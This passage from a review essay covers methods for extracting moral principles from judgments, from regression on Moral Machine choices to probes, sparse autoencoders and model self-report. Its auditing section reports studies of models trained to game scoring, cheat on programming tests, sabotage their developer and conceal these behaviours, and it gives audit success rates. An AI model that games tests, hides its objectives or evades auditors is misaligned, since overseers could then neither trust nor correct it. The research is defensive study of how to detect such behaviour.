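Step 3 compares the simple model with the network rather than directly with people's choices because the recorded choices are noisy. Each recorded result is the true tendency plus noise, so the average squared gap between the model and the record is the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. Among very many dilemmas, the largest gaps will mostly be due to noise. In the dilemma with the largest gap, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Over 99% of 649 participants were recorded as letting the car kill the people, compared with only 11% to 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. The network predicted 17%, so anyone who followed it would have ignored this result.

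The simple model's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas where the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these dilemmas, the simple model predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and 30% did.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what had gone wrong. Suppose a person is worth 1 and a dog 0.2, and the model subtracts 0.5 for crossing illegally and 0.6 for swerving. If the person is crossing illegally and the car must swerve to save her, saving her is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, compared with 0.2 for the dog, and the model gives her a 43% chance of being saved. Adding 1 to the human side whenever the other side is animal raises her chance to 67%. Raising the value of every person would also help here, but it would change the model's predictions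 about saving two people instead of one. Agrawal and colleagues added the principle that humans should come before animals regardless of the signal and the lane.

They then had to make an exception to it, because the revised model made mistakes when the human was a criminal. In a new experiment, participants saved criminals from being sacrificed for a dog less often than they saved other people, by 11% to 28%. The exception could also be stated as a regularity, which is some evidence against the idea that exceptions to moral principles can't be stated, though it doesn't show that the exceptions ever end.

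The models predicted the following shares of choices:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added, such as human against animal and young against old | 76.0% |
| Final model, with further contrasts and combinations | 76.8% |
| Network | 76.8% |

The final model does as well as the network, and a person can read every principle in it. But the added principles raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so the researchers' initial principles already covered most of what could be predicted. The designers of the Moral Machine had also designed the dilemmas to include all six of the first contrasts. The network was useful because the researchers could use it to find these contrasts from the choices alone.

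The model also describes the participants as a group rather than any individual judge. If half the participants always saved the younger side and the other half always saved the larger one, the fitted model would include a trade-off between age and numbers that no participant made.

### What a network found in defendants' photographs

The Moral Machine network, like Guarini's classifier, received its dilemmas already divided into labelled features. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) instead trained a network to predict, from police photographs alone, whether judges in a North Carolina county would jail defendants before trial. By law, that decision should depend on the risk a defendant poses. They had 51,751 cases after filtering.

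Judges jailed about 23% of defendants. The rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose faces the network scored highest and the quarter it scored lowest, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The photograph accounted for 45% of what a fuller model could predict about the decisions by one measure, and 27% by another.

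Familiar explanations covered little of this. Age, sex, race, skin tone, four traits that psychologists had studied (such as how trustworthy a face looks) and people's own guesses about whom a judge would jail together accounted for 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else was in the photographs, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a procedure that left the naming to other people:

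1. A second network generated artificial faces and altered them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while changing as little else as possible. Real faces differ in too many irrelevant ways to be useful here.
2. Participants saw pairs of these faces, guessed which one the first network thought more likely to go to jail, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from a little over 50% to nearly 70%.
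3. The participants described in words what distinguished the faces.
4. Other participants rated real police photographs for the feature that the first group had named. The researchers checked whether these ratings matched the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.
5. The researchers made new pairs that did not differ in this feature, and repeated the process to find another.

Many participants (over 30%, according to a Bocconi University news item) independently said that the faces predicted to avoid jail looked "well-groomed". The second feature was "heavy-faced", meaning a wider, rounder face. The jail rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for the least well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the most well-groomed quarter, and 7 points higher for the least heavy-faced quarter than for the most heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not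 known about either pattern.

The fourth step is the most important because people can find a meaning in almost any pair of pictures. It shows that the names fit real photographs and decisions. The researchers also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, then found broadly similar results in them.

These checks do not show that grooming causes judges to release people, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that it does. For example, a well-groomed defendant may also speak differently in court, and judges may be responding to that. In a further experiment, ordinary participants saw criminal records with randomly altered photographs and decided whom to jail. They more often jailed people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This is good evidence that appearance affected these participants' decisions, but not that it affects judges' decisions.

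If grooming does influence judges, it is probably not one of their reasons. A judge might defend considering a defendant's face on the grounds that it indicates his risk of committing another crime. But risk would have to rise with the network's score almost twice as steeply as it did among released defendants to explain how strongly decisions followed the score. Nobody can measure the risk for defendants in jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake. A record of judgments can therefore reveal a regularity that the judge would not endorse, like the contact principle that many of Cushman's participants rejected once they saw it.

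### Turning preferences into written principles

In both of these studies, people had to look at what the network had found and put it into words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) gives this work to a language model. The record is a set of pairs of texts, each marked with the text someone preferred. The aim is to find a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language, from which a language model can reconstruct those preferences. Formally, this is the list of at most n principles with the highest agreement, which is the percentage of pairs where the model, following the list, prefers the same text as the original judge.

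A language model first proposes principles that might explain the choices. A second model groups similar proposals, and the procedure keeps one from each group. It then tests the remaining principles on the data and keeps those that do well.

The limit of n principles matters because a long enough list could describe every pair. The agreement score also needs a baseline, since guessing gives 50% and a language model with no constitution may already share many of the original judge's preferences. If a model agreed with the judge on 65% of pairs without the principles and on 75% with them, the principles would have added 10 points.

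Applying a principle, unlike calculating a weighted sum, can also require a great deal of unstated knowledge. Ryle made the same point about chess maxims. If the best principle is "prefer the more helpful answer", the model that applies it must decide which answer is more helpful. High agreement would then show that the principle guides a reader who already has the right background, but much of what the judge knew would still be unstated. One way to measure how much is to give the same constitution to several very different models. The more their choices vary, the more the result depends on the background knowledge each model brings to the principles.

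### What the principles leave unexplained

No set of principles in these studies reproduces every judgment. Part of the mismatch is noise, and researchers can estimate how much by having a judge rate the same cases twice, as Hoffman's judges did several days apart. If the two sets of ratings correlate at q, dividing the model's correlation with the ratings by √q corrects for the judge's inconsistency.

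| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of ratings | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Correlation between the model and the ratings | 0.948 | 0.829 |
| The same after correction | About 1 | 0.907 |
| Variation still unexplained | None | 17.7% |

The weighted sum captures everything consistent in the first judge's ratings. It leaves 31% of the variation in the second judge's ratings unexplained, or 17.7% after correcting for the noise that repeated judgments reveal. The remaining variation is consistent. He may have produced it by using combinations of features, or by ignoring differences in the middle of a scale.

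The ratings from Goldberg's 29 clinicians also suggest that the remainder can contain knowledge. Averaging the ratings cancels much of the clinicians' individual inconsistency. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. The clinicians evidently shared a little valid knowledge that a weighted sum of the scores could not express.

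If a neural network predicts new judgments better than a set of stated principles does, it has found a regularity that the principles leave out. In the Moral Machine data, the network did barely better than the final model of stated principles, which was right 76.8% of the time. Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, but this figure is too high because the majorities are calculated from the same choices they are used to predict, including flukes. Most of the model's remaining errors occur because people facing the same dilemma choose differently. These differences look like noise in the pooled record, but each person may be following a principle of her own, which only a record of many judgments by the same person could show.

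An observer may also lack information that the judge had. The detention judges could hear from police, lawyers and relatives, but the data included none of what they heard. If a judge relied on this information, her decisions would look erratic in any model built from the data, even if her principles were simple and she could state them all.

Showing that something cannot be stated is much harder, because a failure to find the words may only mean that nobody has found them yet. The detention study suggests a test. Its participants learned to tell the altered faces apart before anyone asked them to describe the difference, and after two rounds they were still agreeing on names for the features. If, after several more features had been named, people could still learn to predict the network's choices but could no longer agree on a description that helped others predict them, they would be using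 a pattern they could not put into words, as Churchland and Dreyfus would expect.

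## Whether principles can be read from inside a trained network

Policy capturing has to work from verdicts because researchers can't directly inspect a judge's reasoning. With a trained network, they can copy every weight, record every activation and change any of them. They may still not know which principles the network follows, if any, because the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers mean.

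Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model judges by the intention principle, on which harm is worse as a means than as a side effect. They would have to show that

- the model's activations distinguish means from side effects;
- this distinction affects the model's verdicts;
- they have not missed something else that matters, such as whether anyone touches the victim.

### Probes

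To show that a network contains some content, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Here they would give the model many stories about both kinds of harm, record the activations each story produces, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the story as "means" if the total is above a threshold. If it classifies new stories accurately, the activations contain the distinction in a form that is easy to extract.

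A network may represent a distinction without using it to reach verdicts. Suppose one hidden unit switches on for harm as a means and another for physical contact, and the weights from these units to the verdict are −1 and 0, respectively. A probe would detect contact perfectly, but switching the contact unit on or off would never change a verdict.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that also tested whether a network used the information that probes found in it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Their probes could tell from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile on e4, the network made moves that suited a white tile better. This is much stronger evidence that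 the network represents the board than the probes' success alone.

A probe can detect only what researchers have thought to look for, and training it requires examples with known answers. These are easy to get in Othello, where the researchers know the position of every tile. As Chalmers notes, they are much harder to get in realistic settings, and it is not obvious how to get them for a network's goals.

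### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of contents to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Here x is the list of activations that an input produces at some layer, and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, a fixed vector of length 1, and each f is the non-negative strength of that direction in x. The error, e, is whatever the sum leaves out. Researchers call the directions, or the units that measure their strengths, "features". There are usually many more features than activations, but most have a strength of zero for any given input.

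In the standard version, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = |e|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the sum of the squared errors, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. The number λ determines how much the penalty counts.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 features were active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. This is evidence that the model uses the feature as well as containing it. But Chalmers points out that other bridges could also activate the feature, that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did much of the interpreting. Only a little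 over half of London's boroughs had their own feature.

The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations, whether or not the network uses the features in those descriptions. As a result, an autoencoder can split one content into several features. Suppose a network has only two activations. The first is 1 whenever the text mentions a bridge. The second is 0.3 if it is the Golden Gate Bridge and −0.3 if it is Brooklyn Bridge. With λ at 0.4 and the best possible strengths, the loss for either bridge is as follows:

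| Features | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for bridges in general | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| One for bridges in general, and one for what is special about each bridge | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| One for each bridge and none for bridges in general | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The last description has the lowest loss, even though the network has an activation for bridges in general. Someone who read only the list of features would think the network treats the two bridges as unrelated. This matters for finding principles, because a principle needs general contents such as "bridge".

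An autoencoder can also merge contents that usually occur together. Suppose that in nearly all the training texts, harm as a means also involves contact, and that the network represents the two separately, each with a strength of 1. Training would favor a single merged feature, which gives a loss of 0.53, over separate features, which give 0.72. The merged feature might look like one for violence, and nobody could tell from it whether the network follows the intention principle or the contact principle.

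Faint contents can be left out of the description altogether. With the same λ, leaving a separate content of strength below 0.2 in the error adds less to the loss than describing it. The content may still affect the verdict, since a later layer can multiply a small activation by a large weight.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much goes wrong when the true features are known. They constructed artificial data from a set of features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the directions, or the pattern of which features were active, at random:

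| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features predict a label | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well editing the features changes the output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a feature can pass the usual tests even if the network did not learn it, but they do not prove that the features of trained autoencoders are meaningless. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, that autoencoders that work equally well need not find the same features.

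### From features to principles

Even a perfect list of a network's features would not be a list of its principles. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts active in a system, from propositional interpretability, which identifies the propositions the system represents and its attitudes toward them. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, a system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. If a system that handles loan applications represents that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, it also matters greatly whether the system believes this or aims at it.

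Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a goal for the field. A thought log would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. If the system were playing chess, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move.

Existing methods are a long way from this. In his view, the most suggestive step is a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) that combines several probes. One probe finds names in a text, another finds countries, and a third matches each name to its country. From a text about several people, the method can therefore recover that Greg lives in Italy, not just that the text mentions Greg and Italy. But someone has to decide beforehand which kinds of proposition to look for.

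A thought log might still leave out the principles behind a judgment. Chalmers notes that a neural network's active thoughts are in its activations and its standing beliefs are in its weights. Probes and autoencoders read activations, but tacit knowledge does not appear there as a separate item. Suppose a model reads about Evan, who pulls a lever to drop a man in front of a boxcar, and judges that he acted wrongly. A perfect log might record "Evan uses the man as a means" and then "Evan acted wrongly", with nothing in between. The principle would lie in the step between them, as it does in Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise.

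To find such a principle, researchers would have to study the step itself. Chalmers suggests that it would help if a thought log also recorded the support one attitude gives another and the mechanism responsible. If the log showed the same step in cases about boxcars, boats and sharks, and the same weights produced it each time, that would be good evidence of a causal common factor.

### Many explanations for one network

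Evans and Davies answered Quine by saying that the right grammar is the one that matches the causes inside the speaker. This answer works best if only one set of principles matches those causes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one set does, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

One experiment used a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. The network was trained to output 1 if exactly one input is 1. It could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

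The researchers looked for explanations in two ways, both common in the field:

- They searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when the rest is removed, and then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical step such as "both inputs are 1".
- They chose an algorithm beforehand and searched the network for units that behave like its intermediate steps. To pass, the units had to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts.

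The search for circuits found 85 that worked perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. The other search tested only two algorithms. Both passed, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

The numbers are this large partly because the same unit can often be labelled in more than one way. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. If activations above 0.5 count as "yes", the unit computes "at least one input is 1", but if the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "both inputs are 1". The rest of the circuit rules out some labels, but in these networks many remained.

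The search for circuits found more explanations in larger networks. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but they are also far larger than these networks.

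The total overstates the problem because it counts two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it. Someone who wants to know which principle a network follows can tolerate that difference. But the two algorithms in the second search are different, and both passed every intervention.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that this may not matter. Physicists can describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can do the same. This doesn't help someone who wants to say that one principle guides a judgment and another merely fits it, because they need to settle which principle is which.

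### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more general result concerns tests in which researchers swap part of a network's internal state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this notes whether the giver is the person named first or second, and answers with the other one. The test of whether a language model uses this algorithm goes as follows:

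1. Run the model on a sentence in which the person named second is the giver.
2. Run it on another sentence in which the person named first is the giver, and record the activations at some layer.
3. Return to the first sentence, and replace the part of its activations that is supposed to say who the giver is with the same part from the other sentence.
4. Check whether the model now answers with the person named second, as the algorithm predicts.

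The relevant part is usually spread over many units, so researchers use a mapping that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, one part of which stands for the step in the algorithm. They make the swap in this list and then convert the list back into activations. They train the mapping to make the test succeed as often as possible.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect one exists for any algorithm that solves the task and almost any network that solves it. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible answer. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply activations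 that produce that answer. Because the mapping computes the answer itself, the test doesn't show what the network would have done on its own.

(The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can, that the network has enough units in the right order for the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.)

The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings to see whether one could be found in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. With a complicated mapping, the test succeeded almost perfectly even on untrained models with random weights. It also found the algorithm, less reliably, in the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with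 the complicated mapping the test found the algorithm in it from the start.

Researchers had run into the same difficulty with probes. If a network's activations preserve the story, a powerful enough probe can learn to detect whether the story involves harm as a means, so the probe's success would not show that the network itself computes this.

### Narrowing the choice

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which work roughly like a rotation, the test succeeded only as the largest model learned the task. They take this as a reason to favour linear mappings here, but admit they cannot justify the preference formally. Some networks seem to encode some contents non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss these. Linear mappings can also be too permissive, since the test using them sometimes gave the right answer more often than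 the model did.

Another remedy is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. The complicated mapping failed on sentences with names that had not occurred in its training. A mapping that had found where the model records who the giver is should work for any names. This seems the best of the remedies, because it assumes nothing about how the network encodes information. People also use this test on someone who claims to know a principle.

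These remedies help less with the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. Their labels for units were already simple cut-offs, so there was little to restrict. The network had only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so researchers had no new cases on which to test an explanation. Language models can be given an unlimited number of new inputs, so researchers have many more chances to refute a wrong explanation.

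Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it would mean rejecting a completely different account just for having one more unit. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to cover the network's whole state and show that anything it leaves out has no effect. Nanda and colleagues came close to this with modular addition, but nobody has done anything comparable for a moral principle in a language model.

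### Tangled internals behind correct outputs

A network may also contain no tidy explanation, even if its outputs look as if it followed a principle. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture.

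The first network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time, let them choose the ones they liked, and produced variations on the networks that generated those pictures. Nobody set out to make a skull. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took the same arrangement of units, gave it random weights, and trained it by ordinary error correction to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are practically identical.

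A skull is roughly symmetrical, which is a simple principle about the picture. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and both sides of the skull depend on the same units. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the two sides do not match until the last layer, and changing any one weight distorts the skull in ways that make no sense.

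Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals "fractured", because the information behind one regularity is split into disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because things that should be independent affect each other. In Davies's terms, the bred network has a common factor for the two sides of the face, which the copy lacks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two networks as equivalent when we only observe them but giving different results when we intervene.

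Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the copy is just as orderly as the bred network, but in combinations of units instead of single ones. They looked for the main directions of variation in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the bred network still changed in meaningful ways.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may be tangled in the same way, but present this as a hypothesis. Their evidence includes an exchange with GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it had no single method for adding small numbers. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the tangle could remain even if the mistakes disappeared. The skull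 network is tangled despite producing the right image, but if the same can be true of language models, only inspecting their internal workings could confirm the hypothesis.

There are reasons to doubt that training by ordinary error correction generally produces a tangle. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among variations for many generations, which favoured networks whose variations looked meaningful, whereas the trained copy only had to match one picture. The network that learned modular addition was also trained by ordinary error correction, with weight decay, yet it ended up using one formula for every pair of numbers. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that this kind of training always produces a tangle.

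An inspector might find no principle about harm inside a language model either because the model's moral judgments come from many interacting connections rather than a distinct principle, or because her tools missed the principle. She couldn't tell which from the failed search alone.

### Audits with a planted behaviour

Researchers can test how often the tools miss something by planting a tendency in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors detected the objective. One technique from this work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because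 it may reveal things there that it has learned to hide as an assistant.

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it investigate 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising laws that regulate AI.

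Some models learned the planted behaviours from conversations in which an assistant displayed them, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described them. Every model was also trained not to confess. One method used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised examples of confession.

The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After its investigation, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts:

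| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The model continues many plain texts, outside the format of a conversation | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| The model continues many replies whose opening words someone else has chosen | 51.6% |
| A direction meant to make the model more honest is added to its activations | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table uses the model's internals, and it made things worse, partly because the model then confessed to faults that it did not have. The researchers tested five such tools in all, including a sparse autoencoder. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the model had been trained:

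| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained only on good concealment | Confessions also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| From conversations | About the same | 3.8 points worse |

Some clear successes don't show up in the average. In one set of models, the auditor discovered the hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts by chatting. With the autoencoder it succeeded eight times, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about particular laws. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded 14 times. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that only write prompts.

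A case in which the auditor failed is more informative about principles. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed what the model was doing. The auditor had a relevant concept but not the principle connecting it to the model's behaviour.

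That may partly reflect the auditor's limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may make better use of the same evidence. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review of the field, reports that tools such as activation oracles still have not given auditing agents clear gains.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. A short round of extra training changes a small part of a model's representations, often in a readable way, whereas a tendency acquired during the main training may be spread much more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. On the other hand, the models in AuditBench were trained to conceal their behaviours, and natural tendencies need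 not involve concealment.

Another recent approach is to change the model and examine its outputs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this exposed hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them and the examples did not closely resemble them. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with other ways of auditing models.

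### How the laboratories use these methods

AI companies already audit their own models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. This narrow conclusion is appropriate because the test involved only five models and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

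The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explains that the team now chooses tasks on which it can measure whether a method works. He cites research at Anthropic on whether a Claude model can tell that someone is testing it, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complicated methods. The team's summary, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

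This decision is about where effort is most useful, and does not imply that networks contain no readable principles. A company that wants to stop a model from recognising tests needs only one direction that reliably has that effect. To show that a model judges by a certain principle, researchers would also have to rule out other explanations for its judgments, which the simple methods are not designed to do.

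## Whether a network can report what guides its judgments

We often find out why someone did something by asking her, and we can put the same question to a language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared such an answer with what happens inside the model. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with features that people can interpret, and traced which features strengthened which others. Two pathways run side by side:

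- One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

As in a bag of heuristics, neither pathway is enough alone, but together they give the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

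When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But in that conversation it had used the same two pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers are right, but it learns to explain addition from texts in which people explain how they add, and nothing in this training makes the explanation match the method.

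The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the model doesn't carry the 1. It gets 95 rather than 85 because it also estimates the size of the answer. Anyone who saw the problem and the answer could have given the same explanation, so it isn't evidence that the model has access to its own steps.

The interpretable features only approximate the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say they gain satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. An intervention supports their account of how the model computes the last digit. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When they replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

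Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, like those in the network that learned modular addition. The schoolbook explanation would probably be wrong about how that model adds, too.

### Reporting trained preferences

Models that explain one judgment wrongly may still be able to report what guides others. A fair test needs a judgment whose basis the researchers know and the model could not guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to make such judgments. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character's options always differed in the same five attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, drawn separately for each character,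 and the character chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has 0.9 for area and 0.4 for ceiling height, while condo B has 0.2 and 0.3.

- Condo A: (−60 × 0.9) + (80 × 0.4) = −22
- Condo B: (−60 × 0.2) + (80 × 0.3) = 12

Macbeth chooses B, the smaller condo with the lower ceilings.

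The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind them, much as in policy capturing. Finally, they asked the models to imagine making a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

Because the weights were random, it was no help to know what people usually like in a condo. The models never chose and reported in the same conversation, so they could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices. One loophole remained. Training might have left some of a model's ordinary preferences in place, and it could have guessed those from common sense. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models and compared their answers with the weights that the fine-tuned models were using. The table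 gives the correlations between the reported weights and those estimated from choices:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, reported after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
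| Other preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To train the models in self-report, the researchers gave them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, so they had to judge for themselves which cereal Jean Valjean, for example, would like. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

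The models were clearly not just guessing the trained weights. Their success with other preferences is harder to interpret, because general knowledge helps there. A different model with the same idea of Jean Valjean might state the weights just as well. Training in self-report may only have taught the models to turn such ideas into numbers on the right scale. A useful control would be to train a second model on the same reports and ask it to guess the first model's weights.

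Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Training on choices may have created a separate tendency to state the matching weights, so the reports could be accurate without depending on whatever produces the choices. Researchers could test this by changing the mechanism behind the choices so that Macbeth no longer cared about ceilings. If the model's report changed too, the choice and the report would share a cause. If the model kept reporting the old weight, its earlier reports would have been right for some other reason.

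### Describing and predicting oneself

The method comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues gave models broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk, by fine-tuning them on examples of the behaviour. The researchers never named the tendency in the examples or hinted at it in later prompts, but the models could still describe it with significant accuracy.

Researchers need to test models with opposite tendencies to rule out a stock self-description, since the same answer cannot be right about both. Even then, correct answers could come from association. People who write about gambling also use words like "bold", so a model that has learned to gamble may become more likely to call itself bold without examining its own tendencies. Plunkett and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because few texts describe someone who dislikes floor area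 but wants high ceilings.

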